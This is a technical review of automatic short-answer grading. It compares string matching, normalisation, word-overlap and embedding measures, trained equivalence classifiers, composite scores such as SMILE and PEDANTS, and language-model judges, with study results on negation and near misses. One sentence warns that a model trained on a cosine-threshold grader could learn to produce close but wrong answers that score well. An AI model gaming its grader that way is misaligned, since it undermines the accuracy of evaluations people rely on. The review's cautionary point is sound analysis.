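Text processing, which combined text substitutions with symbolic evaluation, achieved most of the improvement over string matching. It beat two of the three GPT-4o prompts and averaged 0.006 seconds per answer, compared with 2.79 seconds for step-by-step grading. But its rules came from Rori's own grading system, so they may work less well on answers from another platform.

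GPT-4o sometimes failed where a simple rule would have worked. When the reference was "D" and a student wrote "d", the step-by-step grader solved the problem itself, got it wrong and rejected the answer. Lower-casing would have matched the two. Simple rules fail on other answers because grading them requires the question. For example, the reference answer to "1/5 × 2/3 = _ /15" is 2, and one student wrote "2/15". Rori's existing grader marked this wrong, but a person marked it correct because the student had given the whole fraction instead of the missing part. Comparing values would also fail, because 2/15 does not equal 2.

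Small differences in grading added up over a lesson. Henkel and colleagues fed the grades into a statistical model that estimates whether a student has mastered a lesson. String matching led to wrong estimates for 6.9% of 2,388 students, compared with 2.6% for step-by-step grading. The errors clustered in lessons where an answer can take several forms. In a lesson on converting decimals to fractions, one student's estimated probability of mastery was 0.30 with string matching and 0.99 with human grades.

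Normalising notation may be less necessary with newer language-model graders. The grading prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives the model explicit rules, for example that "1/2" equals "0.5". In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b correctly graded 113 of 114 test answers to mathematics problems, including all 14 that differed only in notation and all six that were off by one. Its only mistake was accepting an empty answer, which a simple automated check can catch. The researchers constructed these cases themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would grade the stranger answers that students write.

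### Embeddings need less preprocessing

Sentence encoders need less normalisation than word-overlap measures because the text they were trained on already contains "runs" and "running" in similar contexts. Stemming produces fragments such as "univers" that seldom occur in that text, and deleting "not" removes negation, which the encoders already handle poorly.

Cann and colleagues followed this division when they compared tweets with press releases. For Jaccard and TF-IDF they removed stop words and applied the Porter stemmer, but for embeddings they removed only shortened links from the tweets. They split the text with scikit-learn. If they kept its default pattern, "1.5 degrees" would have become "degrees", losing a number that matters in tweets about climate change. They didn't test embeddings on stemmed text, so their results don't show how much harm stemming would do there.

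Converting numbers is more promising for embeddings, because it makes "4" and "four" identical before they reach the encoder. Words may be a better common form than digits here, since Deng and colleagues found that most encoders compared numbers slightly better when they were written as words. A grader could therefore convert to digits for Jaccard and to words for embeddings. "Four" and "five" may still get a high cosine similarity in either form, so when the reference is a number, comparing the values directly is safer.

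## Can these measures tell a paraphrase from a wrong answer that shares its words?

A program can convert "four" to "4" with a short list of number words, but no list covers every way to reword a sentence, so some correct answers will still share few words with the reference. Some wrong answers will share nearly all of its words. Lowering the similarity threshold accepts more of the reworded answers but also more of the wrong ones.

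Reworded answers are common enough to change which model appears better. Sekharan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of which can't be answered from the passage. By exact match, Gemini scored 86.7 and Claude scored 85.2. When another language model gave credit to answers that meant the same or nearly the same as a reference, Claude rose to 92.8 and Gemini to 91.7.

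### Six ways to change an answer

The table shows six small changes. The TF-IDF weights come from the two texts being compared, as before. The last column describes tendencies because the cosine depends on the encoder.

| Change | Reference | Candidate | Correct? | Jaccard | TF-IDF cosine | Embedding cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "high blood pressure" | "hypertension" | yes | 0 | 0 | Usually high |
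| Alias | "Mark Twain" | "Samuel Clemens" | yes | 0 | 0 | High only if the encoder has learned that the names belong together |
| Negation | "The drug is safe" | "The drug is not safe" | no | 0.80 | 0.82 | High |
| Reversed relation | "France invaded Russia" | "Russia invaded France" | no | 1 | 1 | High, although word order has some effect |
| Missing detail | "infrequent rain" | "rain" | no | 0.50 | 0.58 | Fairly high |
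| Added detail | "Paris" | "Paris, France" | yes | 0.50 | 0.58 | Fairly high |

With a threshold of 0.5, Jaccard and TF-IDF cosine grade only one of the six pairs correctly, "Paris, France". Exact match grades three correctly, because it rejects all six and three of the answers are wrong.

The missing-detail example comes from Bulian and colleagues. The question asks what is typical of Southern California's weather besides many sunny days, so leaving out "infrequent" makes the answer wrong. Adding "France" does no harm, but the lexical scores are identical because each change involves one word of a two-word text.

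BERTScore tends to behave like the embedding scores. In the negated sentence, four of the five words still have a close match in the reference. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists another kind of near miss, a modifier attached to the wrong noun. For example, "a red car and a blue house" and "a blue car and a red house" have a Jaccard score of 1 because they contain the same words.

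### What people accept as the same answer

Bulian and colleagues measured how often an answer is right even though it doesn't exactly match the reference answer. They took answers that older reading models had copied from SQuAD passages, removed the exact matches, and collected 23,260 human ratings of the remaining 17,655 examples. Raters saw the question, the passage and both answers, and applied the one-way definition of equivalence. They judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. Two ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time, so the task was fairly clear to people.

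Token F1 poorly predicted whether an answer was judged equivalent to the reference. A sizeable share of answers were equivalent at every F1 level above zero, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that an answer is twice as good as one with 0.3. "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", although the two make different claims about different classes of problems. A correct answer can also score 0, as "Napoleon" does against "Napoleon's".

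Bulian and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier, called BEM, on 9,090 of the examples to predict the verdicts. BEM agreed with the raters on 89.8% of the test examples. Token F1, which counts shared words, agreed on 82.9%, and BERTScore, which compares meanings, agreed on only 70.9%, each with the threshold that worked best on the training examples. The large gain therefore came from training on the verdicts, not from comparing meanings. A symmetrical version of BEM reached only 84.6%, which suggests that it matters which answer is the reference.

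BEM is risky for grading today's language models because every candidate answer in its training data was a piece of the passage, so an added detail was usually true. A generative model can invent a middle name or an exact date, and in a small experiment BEM generally accepted answers with invented details like these.

A year earlier, Risch and colleagues tested their cross-encoder, Semantic Answer Similarity (SAS), against seven other measures. They labelled 942 English and 425 German answer pairs as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent. They also used 3,658 pairs that were already labelled, from NQ-open, a set of questions from Google searches. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human labels, separately for pairs with and without shared words.

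| Measure | English, none shared | English, some shared | German, none shared | German, some shared | NQ-open, none shared | NQ-open, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore, standard encoder | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

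When the answers share no words, token F1 is always 0, so only the other measures are informative. When they do share words, sentence embeddings do about as well as token F1 on the German and NQ-open pairs, and SAS still clearly outperforms both.

The English and German results provide little evidence about wrong answers. Each pair consisted of two reference answers that different people had given to the same question, so Risch and colleagues were mostly testing how well a measure recognises variation among accepted answers. Only NQ-open included model predictions, some of them wrong, and every semantic measure had its lowest correlations on that dataset.

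### Opposites that score higher than paraphrases

Later researchers created the wrong answers on purpose. Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, started with programming requests from the website Stack Overflow. A tool rewrote each request in several ways, for example by replacing words with synonyms, adding or removing a negation, or replacing words with antonyms. People checked a sample of 163 pairs of each type. These are the average scores:

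| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a score | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

TF-IDF scored negated requests twice as high as paraphrases. The embedding models removed most of that gap, but all-mpnet-base-v2 still scored negated requests slightly higher, and OpenAI's model scored the two about the same. Both embedding models gave unrelated requests very low scores, so they can at least detect an off-topic answer.

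The study's finding that opposites were identified as similar up to 99.9% of the time comes from testing CodeBERT, an encoder for program code, on altered programs. For text, Nikiema and colleagues report that embeddings wrongly matched about 96% of pairs with different meanings, including unrelated ones. That is hard to reconcile with the average scores of 0.03 and 0.07 for unrelated requests. The synonym pairs may not all be true paraphrases, since replacing words automatically can change a sentence's meaning and GPT-4o gave the pairs only 0.72.

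Nikiema and colleagues recommend trying Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, instead of cosine. For vectors of length 1, the two are linked by

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

so changing from one to the other can't change which pair is closer. On text, the change made almost no difference. On code it lowered CodeBERT's scores considerably, but programs with altered behaviour still averaged 0.76 and equivalent programs 0.69. The scores moved down the scale without putting the right pairs on top.

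Cosine similarity can be higher for a negation than for a harmless rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the original sentence gives 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, attributes these results to the way people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one added or changed word, while a paraphrase replaces many. Frias' reversals had an average Jaccard score of about 0.72 with the original sentence, compared with about 0.06 for the full rewordings. On pairs like these, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder settings and task, giving an AUC of exactly 0.

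Frias then varied wording and meaning independently, writing four variants of each of 20 original sentences. The variants kept or reversed the meaning and shared many or few words with the original. When reversals and paraphrases both had a Jaccard score of about 0.72, the two strongest encoders separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. Reversing the meaning does change these encoders' scores, but in ordinary writing the larger change in wording masks the effect.

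A fixed threshold is unreliable because the answers a grader receives vary in how many words they share with the reference. For the same encoder, the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few. Frias also tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building language-model applications. By default, this grader accepts answers with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more. Depending on the encoder, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, and it accepted correct answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

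Frias' test is small, with one annotator and ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and overlap. The texts are instructions and research hypotheses, so the error rates won't apply directly to quiz answers. The explanation should still apply to answers of about a sentence. It doesn't apply to one-word answers, because "Paris" shares no words with either "Madrid" or a synonym. Embeddings have a separate problem with one-word answers, because they place related words close together.

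A grader can avoid a fixed threshold by listing wrong answers as well as right ones and checking which kind the candidate is closer to. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, supplies both kinds of reference. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) compared 33 pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions that differed in wording but not in meaning. Rewording lowered the average similarity to the closest correct reference from 97.0 to 69.2 on BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, but it didn't change the verdicts from comparing right and wrong references. The method depends on someone having predicted the wrong answers.

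Encoders can also learn to separate opposites. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that only some models could distinguish sentences with the same meaning from sentences with different meanings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained encoders further on sets of three sentences written by a language model, to make the encoders more sensitive to negation and to hedges such as "might". According to its title, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* found that similar training makes encoders worse at searching unfamiliar material. That probably matters less for grading than for search.

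### Can a language model notice one changed detail?

*The Veln(ia)s is in the Details* (Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues, 2025) uses wrong answers that are closer to what an examiner would meet. The researchers generated 502 Latvian and 690 Lithuanian questions with reference answers from Wikipedia. GPT-4o and a smaller Llama model then rewrote the answers by rule. The models made answers wrong by changing a detail such as a name, date or place, or by replacing a key term with another from the same field. For correct versions, they used synonyms, added background or related names, or turned the sentence into an exclamation.

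One of the examples given to the rewriting model changes "Latvia declared independence in 1918" to "Latvia declared independence in 1920". The two sentences have a Jaccard score of 0.67 in both Latvian and English. A correct answer that added a sentence of background would score lower.

Seven language models then judged whether each rewritten answer matched its reference. The table gives the F1 of their verdicts, with precision and recall calculated over whole answers instead of tokens. The prompts for the last two columns included worked examples.

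| Model | Latvian | Lithuanian | Latvian, with examples | Lithuanian, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

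EuroLLM's very low scores are mainly due to formatting. Without examples, it never began its reply with "True" or "False", and the program counted any reply it couldn't parse as an error. Mistral 7B did worse with examples, particularly at identifying wrong answers in Latvian.

These near misses were easy for models that are now two years old, even in languages with relatively little training text. Kostiuk and colleagues had expected almost perfect results, because a model can tell that 1918 and 1920 differ without knowing when Latvia became independent. They didn't test Jaccard or embeddings on the same answers, so the study doesn't show how much better the language models were. The reference answers were also long, averaging 24 words in Latvian and 29 in Lithuanian. Native speakers rejected 14 of 238 sampled GPT-4o rewrites in Latvian and 5 of 240 in Lithuanian, so a few of the labels are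 probably wrong.

### What a score loses without the question

Some answers are equivalent only in the context of a particular question. Bulian and colleagues give the example "Did Tesla graduate from the university?", with the reference "no" and the candidate "He never graduated from the university". The two strings share no words, and without the question they aren't about the same thing. If the question were "Did Tesla leave without graduating?", the same candidate would mean "yes".

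Sometimes even knowing the question is not enough to tell whether two answers agree. If the question asks for the date of the last Olympics, "4 months ago" means the same as "February 2022" only if someone answers in June 2022.

Adding the question to BEM's input raised its accuracy on one model's answers from 89.3% to 90.7%, eliminating about an eighth of the errors. The gain was modest, presumably because two answers to the same SQuAD question can usually be compared without the question. Adding the passage as well lowered accuracy to 89.5%. Bulian and colleagues estimated that only 2–3% of examples need the passage, so the classifier had few chances to learn how to use it.

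Sekharan and colleagues also used a judge that was given the question and passage but no reference, and it scored both models at about 98. The rise from about 92 can't be attributed to the question alone, because this judge could also give credit for answers to questions that SQuAD labels unanswerable. The judge that compared answers with references gave those answers no credit.

Another approach is to combine the question with each answer before comparing. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, turn each answer into a full statement, so that "no" becomes something like "Tesla did not graduate from the university". A second model estimates whether one statement entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. In each direction, the score is

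D = P(entails) + 0.3 × P(neither)

and the final score, called CAP, is 0.85 times D from reference to candidate plus 0.15 times D from candidate to reference.

The test used 8,827 candidate answers to school and university questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them to fit eight classes, from exact matches to contradictions, and people checked 1,638 of the labels. A measure passes a comparison between two answers if it gives the one from the better class a higher score. On the 7,827 answers held back for testing, CAP passed 77.7% of comparisons, BERTScore 56.2% and ROUGE-L, which looks for words shared in the same order, 55.4%. Guessing would pass 50%. The test didn't include Jaccard or the cosine of sentence embeddings.

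When a correct answer had extra details, most measures couldn't distinguish true details from false ones. BERTScore ranked the answer with true additions above the one with false additions in only 31% of comparisons, while CAP did so in 69%.

Even if the second model is always certain and correct, CAP's formula penalizes a candidate more for adding a true detail than for leaving one out. If a candidate leaves out a detail, the reference entails the candidate but not the reverse, so CAP is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.90. If a candidate adds a true detail, the candidate entails the reference but not the reverse, so CAP is 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.41. In the test, CAP scored the fuller answer above the incomplete one only 16% of the time.

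This is the opposite of what Bulian and colleagues' definition requires. A grader could weight the candidate-to-reference direction more heavily. In a trial with a weight of 0.7 on that direction and no credit for "neither", the rank correlation with the eight classes was 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the chosen settings. That loss may be acceptable for short factual answers.

Models that detect contradictions also need testing on new material. The one Frias tried had an AUC of 0.83 on the first set of sentences and 0.53, close to chance, on sentences from a separate writing session.

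### Is there still a case for semantic measures?

Near misses are far more common in studies of them than in ordinary grading. Yotkova and colleagues also had people classify 2,997 answers that three language models had given without being told to make mistakes. About 64% were correct but reworded, different from the reference, or longer than it, and only 8% matched it exactly. Direct contradictions made up 0.6%. Another 14% were wrong in other ways, and some of these may have been near misses, such as the wrong name from the right field. In a sample like this, most of the errors made by a measure that depends on shared words would be rejections of correct answers.

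That is a good argument for some semantic measure, but a weaker one for a cosine threshold. Embeddings help most when a correct answer shares no words with the reference, and the NQ-open results suggest they add almost nothing when the two overlap. They can sensibly be used to find possible paraphrases among the answers that fail exact match, with a grader that reads the question deciding which are correct. A high cosine alone should not be enough to mark an answer correct, especially in training, where a model could learn to produce close but wrong answers that score well.

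A better measure of meaning can't make up for a missing reference. Many of the correct answers in Yotkova and colleagues' sample were valid alternatives, as when "Mars" and "Jupiter" are both acceptable but the reference lists only one. For GPT-4o's answers, CAP averaged 0.79 for paraphrases but only 0.32 for these alternatives, little more than its average of 0.26 for wrong answers. The questions came from multiple-choice tests with the options removed, which makes such alternatives unusually common. When a question allows several answers, adding them to the references will help more than changing the encoder.

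## Does combining several measures into one score help?

Word-overlap measures tend to give low scores to correct paraphrases, while embeddings tend to give high scores to wrong answers on the right topic. A composite score, a single grade computed from several measures, might reduce both kinds of error, but only if the measures fail on different answers and the combining rule favours whichever one is right.

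The table describes five common rules. The letters *x*, *y* and *z* stand for scores from three measures, each between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Combined score | Effect of one low score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | ux + vy + wz, with weights that add up to 1 | Higher scores can make up for it |
| Maximum | The highest of x, y and z | None |
| Product | x × y × z | It pulls the total down, and a single 0 makes the total 0 |
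| Gate | 0 if the answer fails a chosen check, otherwise its usual score | Failing the chosen check is fatal |
| Trained classifier | A probability learned from answers that people have marked | Depends on the marked answers |

### An equal average on the apples question

Suppose a grader averages Jaccard, TF-IDF cosine and embedding cosine with equal weights. The embedding cosine depends on the encoder, so the table shows the range of each combined score as that cosine goes from 0 to 1. The reference is again "There are four apples". The number check converts number words to digits and passes a candidate only if it contains the same numbers as the reference.

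| Candidate | Correct? | Average | Maximum | Product | Number check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | yes | 0–0.33 | 0–1 | 0 | pass |
| "four" | yes | 0.21–0.54 | 0.38–1 | 0–0.09 | pass |
| "There are 4 apples" | yes | 0.40–0.73 | 0.60–1 | 0–0.36 | pass |
| "There are five apples" | no | 0.40–0.73 | 0.60–1 | 0–0.36 | fail |
| "There are four or five apples" | no | 0.46–0.79 | 0.71–1 | 0–0.47 | fail |

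The correct answer "4" averages at most 1/3, even with a perfect score from the encoder, because both lexical scores are 0. The wrong answer "There are five apples" averages at least 0.40 unless its cosine is negative. Any threshold low enough to accept "4" therefore also accepts the wrong answer, and a better encoder can't fix this.

The average fails partly because it counts word overlap twice. Jaccard and TF-IDF cosine rank these five candidates identically, so adding TF-IDF to Jaccard provides almost no information. Averaging the three scores equally therefore gives word overlap two-thirds of the weight. Adding Dice as a fourth measure would raise that to three-quarters.

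Averaging also gives little weight to the one word that makes "There are five apples" wrong. A wrong answer can outscore a correct one even when no numbers are involved. "The drug is not safe" averages at least 0.54 against "The drug is safe", while "hypertension" can't average more than 0.33 against "high blood pressure" because the two share no words.

Changing the weights helps only if the encoder already prefers the right answer. Suppose it gives "4" a cosine 0.10 higher than "There are five apples", and the embedding has weight *w*. The two lexical measures share the remaining weight and score the wrong answer about 0.60 higher. "4" comes out ahead only if

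0.10 × w > 0.60 × (1 − w)

which requires a *w* above 0.86. At that point the grader is little more than an embedding threshold.

### What the maximum and the product do instead

Taking the maximum of the measures means the score for "4" is no longer capped and could reach 1. But "There are five apples" scores at least 0.60, and an encoder may well rate it higher than "4" because it is a full sentence that differs from the reference by one word.

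Taking the maximum of several measures also combines their false accepts. If two measures each accept 10% of wrong answers, accepting any answer that passes either one lets through between 10% and 20% of wrong answers, depending on how much the two measures' errors overlap. The maximum also favours measures whose scores run high. Cosines from an E5 encoder seldom fall below 0.7, so the maximum of Jaccard and an E5 cosine is usually the E5 cosine.

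Taking the maximum score makes more sense across references than across measures. *SQuAD* scores each answer against every reference and keeps the highest token F1, because a correct answer needs to match only one reference.

Multiplying the measures has the opposite weakness, because a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The answer "4" therefore scores 0 with any encoder. This may suit a search for copied text, where all the measures should be high, but it also gives 0 to every correct answer that shares no words with the reference.

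If every measure scores a wrong answer above the right one, so will their average, maximum and product. Word-overlap measures are especially likely to share mistakes. Zhao and Li point out that a science answer can share words with the reference while reversing cause and effect. Adding another count of shared words won't reveal the reversal. Correcting a shared mistake requires a different kind of information, such as the value of a number in the answer.

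### A check that the answer must pass first

*DROP* (2019), a reading test that requires reasoning about numbers in a passage, uses a gate of this kind. Its token F1 is 0 whenever the numbers in the candidate and the reference don't match, whatever other words they share. On the apples question, this would lower the score of "There are five apples" from 0.75 to 0.

A gate can reject an answer but can't raise its score. The answer "4" passes the number check, but its token F1 against "There are four apples" is 0, or 0.40 after number conversion. So when a question asks for a quantity, the grader should also use the check to accept an answer that consists only of the correct number.

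The number check must convert numbers to a standard form before comparing them, or it will reject correct answers. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists correct answers that scored a token F1 of 0, including "56,000" for "56000", "1,472 kilometres" for "1472 km" and "Second" for "2". In another case, the model answered "4" but the reference was "D", the letter of a multiple-choice option. A number check can't help here because the reference contains no number.

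Matching numbers don't guarantee a correct answer either. "There are four pears" and "There are not four apples" both pass the number check, so when the candidate is a sentence, the grader still has to read the other words.

### Separate scores show why an answer failed

A combined score doesn't show which measure raised or lowered it. An average of 0.30 could come from a paraphrase that scored 0 on Jaccard and TF-IDF and 0.90 on sentence embeddings, or from an answer that scored 0.30 on all three. A teacher reviewing rejected answers would want to recheck the paraphrase, but couldn't identify it from the average alone.

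The pattern of separate scores is more useful:

| Word overlap | Embedding cosine | Number check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Pass | The right number in another notation or a shorter answer |
| High | High | Fail | The reference sentence with the wrong number |
| Low | High | No number in the reference | A paraphrase, or a wrong answer on the same topic |
| Low | Low | No number in the reference | A wrong answer, or a correct alternative missing from the references |

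Each measure and encoder needs its own cut-off for "high" and "low". The last two rows aren't enough to determine a grade, but the grader can use them to choose which answers to send to a person or a language model.

*Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) keeps its measures separate when describing a dataset. They include each answer's similarity to the question, to the passage, and to the description of a full-credit answer. They also include the share of the answer's word pairs that appear in the full-credit description and the share that appear in the description of a no-credit answer.

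Comparing an answer with the question can show when its score comes only from repeating the question. The wrong answer "There are five apples" has a Jaccard score of 0.60 against the reference and 0.50 against the question, "How many apples are there?". The correct answer "There are 4 apples" has the same two scores, so they cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

### Fixed weights and learned weights

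Measures should have similar scales if they are to count equally in an average. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *UAlberta at SemEval-2024 Task 1*, give the example of one method that usually scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and another that scores between 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, the second method can change the average by twice as much as the first. They therefore rescaled each method's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1.

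This rescaling depends on the other answers in the batch, so one unusually low score can shift everyone's grades. A grader could avoid this by setting the scale once, from an earlier sample.

Shi and colleagues tested combinations of measures on sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness. Relatedness differs from answer equivalence, since "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are closely related but contradictory. The results still show how much averaging similar measures can add. In English, embeddings from two language models had rank correlations of 0.774 and 0.752 with the human ratings, and their average had 0.775.

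Combining methods with learned weights did only slightly better than the best single method. The researchers trained four language models to predict relatedness, then trained another model to combine their predictions. The combination scored 0.856, compared with 0.849 for the best of the four. Most of the improvement over the plain embeddings therefore came from training the individual models on human ratings.

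Weights learned on one set of answers can also make a combined score worse than its best component on another set. Shi and colleagues applied the model trained on English to 12 other languages, after translating the sentences into English. Averaged over all 13 languages, it beat each of its parts, scoring 0.700 against 0.684 for the best one. But it scored below one of its parts in Spanish (0.604 against 0.640) and in Moroccan Arabic (0.480 against 0.561).

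### SMILE: a sentence score and a keyword score

Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SMILE*, designed a composite for grading short factual answers. Reference answers in such tests are often a word or two, while language models reply in sentences, so SMILE compares the reply with both a full sentence and the original short reference. It first converts the texts to lower case, removes punctuation and lemmatises the words. The rest works as follows:

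1. A small language model turns the question and the reference into a sentence, called the synthetic answer. For the question "What is the Conversion Rate for Event?" and the reference "8", it wrote "The conversion rate of an event is 8". This happens once per test, before any grading.
2. An encoder compares the candidate with the synthetic answer. The sentence score is (1 + cosine) / 2, which puts it between 0 and 1.
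3. The keyword score is the average of two parts. One is a string match, which is 1 if the original reference appears in the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. The other is the highest rescaled cosine between the reference and any short phrase in the candidate.
4. The total is 0.3 × the sentence score + 0.7 × the keyword score.
5. A total above 0.67 counts as correct.

The formula printed in the paper also multiplies the total by ½, which would cap the score at 0.5, so no answer could pass. This is presumably a misprint, because the paper gives the range as 0 to 1.

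With these settings, the string match seems to decide every verdict, though the embeddings can still change the score. If a candidate doesn't contain the reference, its keyword score is at most 0.5 and its total at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, just below the threshold. If it does contain the reference, some phrase in it should match the reference perfectly, so the keyword score is 1 and the total is at least 0.70, which passes.

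The actual program may work differently from the formula. Kendre and colleagues report different accuracies for SMILE and for string matching alone, which the formula explains only if the two handled the text differently. Anyone using SMILE for pass-or-fail grades should check this threshold first.

Suppose SMILE grades the apples question with "four" as the short reference and "There are four apples" as the synthetic answer. By the formula, it correctly rejects "There are five apples", because the string match checks only for the keyword, so repeating the question's wording earns no credit. But it also rejects "4" and accepts "There are four or five apples". Converting numbers first would fix the rejection of "4", but SMILE would still accept the hedged answer.

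#### How well SMILE matched people

Kendre and colleagues tested SMILE on 225 answers, 25 from each of nine datasets. Three datasets had questions about text, three about images and three about videos. Four of the researchers marked the answers. For each dataset, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between each grader's scores and the human marks, then averaged the correlations:

| Grader | All nine datasets, original references | All nine, synthetic answers | Three text datasets, original references | Three text datasets, synthetic answers |
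|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.921 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4o | 0.683 | 0.784 | 0.579 | 0.803 |
| String match | 0.590 | 0.161 | 0.741 | 0.166 |
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 0.450 | 0.358 | 0.460 | 0.145 |

The paper reports an average correlation of 0.486 for embedding cosine with the original references, but computes this by counting a negative correlation on one dataset as positive. With the negative sign kept, the average is 0.450.

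SMILE clearly beat plain embedding cosine, but its lead over GPT-4o is much less certain. With the original references, GPT-4o had a correlation of only 0.294 on the MRQA text dataset. Without MRQA, the gap narrows to 0.748 against 0.732. With synthetic answers, the two were nearly equal, and GPT-4o's correlation on MRQA rose to 0.944. A set of 25 answers is too small for precise comparisons, since a correlation of 0.76 on one such set has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.89.

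The marking rules may also have favoured SMILE. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the right answer, even if it added possibly false details. This is nearly the same rule that string matching uses. The printed prompt for GPT-4o also describes each item as a "video-based" question, which is odd for grading text.

QA-Eval, a set of about 10,000 answers to factual questions, gives firmer evidence because it is a larger test. SMILE's scores had a correlation of 0.816 with human judgements, and GPT-4o's had 0.821. But GPT-4o was prompted to extract the key facts first, which Kendre and colleagues found made it less accurate. SMILE therefore roughly matched GPT-4o performing below its best, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

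#### Which part of SMILE matters?

Kendre and colleagues removed the parts of SMILE one at a time to find out which were useful. In their results table, removing the keyword score barely lowers the correlation, from 0.790 to 0.782, while removing the sentence score lowers it to 0.415. This contradicts their text, where they call the keyword score critical and describe its removal as a significant loss.

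The table's two row labels are probably swapped. Without the keyword score, SMILE is just an embedding comparison with the synthetic answer, and plain embedding cosine reached 0.358 on that comparison, much closer to 0.415 than to 0.782.

If so, almost all of the combined score's performance came from the keyword score. The keyword score reached 0.782 on its own, and adding the sentence score raised this by only 0.008. On the three text datasets, the addition lowered the result from 0.941 to 0.896. The synthetic answers affect only the sentence score, so a grader of short text answers could probably leave out both the sentence score and the synthetic answers.

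Combining measures did help within the keyword score. Adding the highest phrase cosine to the string match raised the correlation from 0.590 to 0.782, though lemmatisation may account for some of the gain. The two parts complement each other because the string match checks strictly for the answer, while the cosine gives partial credit for related words, such as "kitten" for "cat". Both ignore the rest of the sentence, unlike Jaccard and whole-sentence cosine.

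The exact weight mattered less than which measures were combined. Kendre and colleagues found that results were fairly stable for any sentence weight up to 0.5 and gradually declined above that.

### PEDANTS: learning when overlap is enough

PEDANTS, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses overlap scores along with its estimates of the question type and of which rule should decide whether the answer is correct.

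The rules come from quiz competitions. Well-known aliases are acceptable, but numbers and dates must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation. An answer may leave out inessential details or add correct ones, but irrelevant or inaccurate additions make it wrong. Under two further rules, high word overlap doesn't prove equivalence, and an answer can be correct without being on the reference list.

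PEDANTS grades an answer in four steps:

1. A classifier estimates the question type from the question and the reference, giving a probability for each of "who", "why", "how", "what", "when", "where" and "which".
2. Another classifier reads the question, reference and candidate and gives a probability for each of the seven rules.
3. The program removes punctuation, lemmatises the words, and computes token F1, precision and recall.
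4. A final classifier combines all of these with the TF-IDF weights of the words in the question and both answers.

The classifier here receives the TF-IDF weight of each word separately, instead of a single cosine score computed from all the weights, so it can learn that particular words make an answer more or less likely to be correct.

All three classifiers use logistic regression. The final one adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight, to get a total *t*, and the probability that the answer is correct is

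1 / (1 + e^(−t))

This lets the classifier accept "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" but reject "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021", even though both pairs have the same token F1. A "who" question and the alias rule can raise *t* for the name, while a "when" question and the exact-date rule can lower it for the year.

To train PEDANTS, Li and colleagues combined the 9,090 training examples from Bulian and colleagues with 3,989 that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 often got the rule on numbers wrong, for example by treating "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. The researchers checked 300 more of its examples, mostly about numbers, and corrected 180 of the verdicts.

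Li and colleagues then compared PEDANTS with human verdicts on answers to questions from eight datasets. It was more consistent across datasets than exact match, token F1 and BERTScore, whose agreement with people ranged from about 25% to 90%. PEDANTS ranked models in the same order as people did on four of six datasets with answers from several models. GPT-4 was the most reliable grader overall, but it took 140 minutes and cost about $120 to grade 10,000 answers. PEDANTS took one minute on an ordinary processor.

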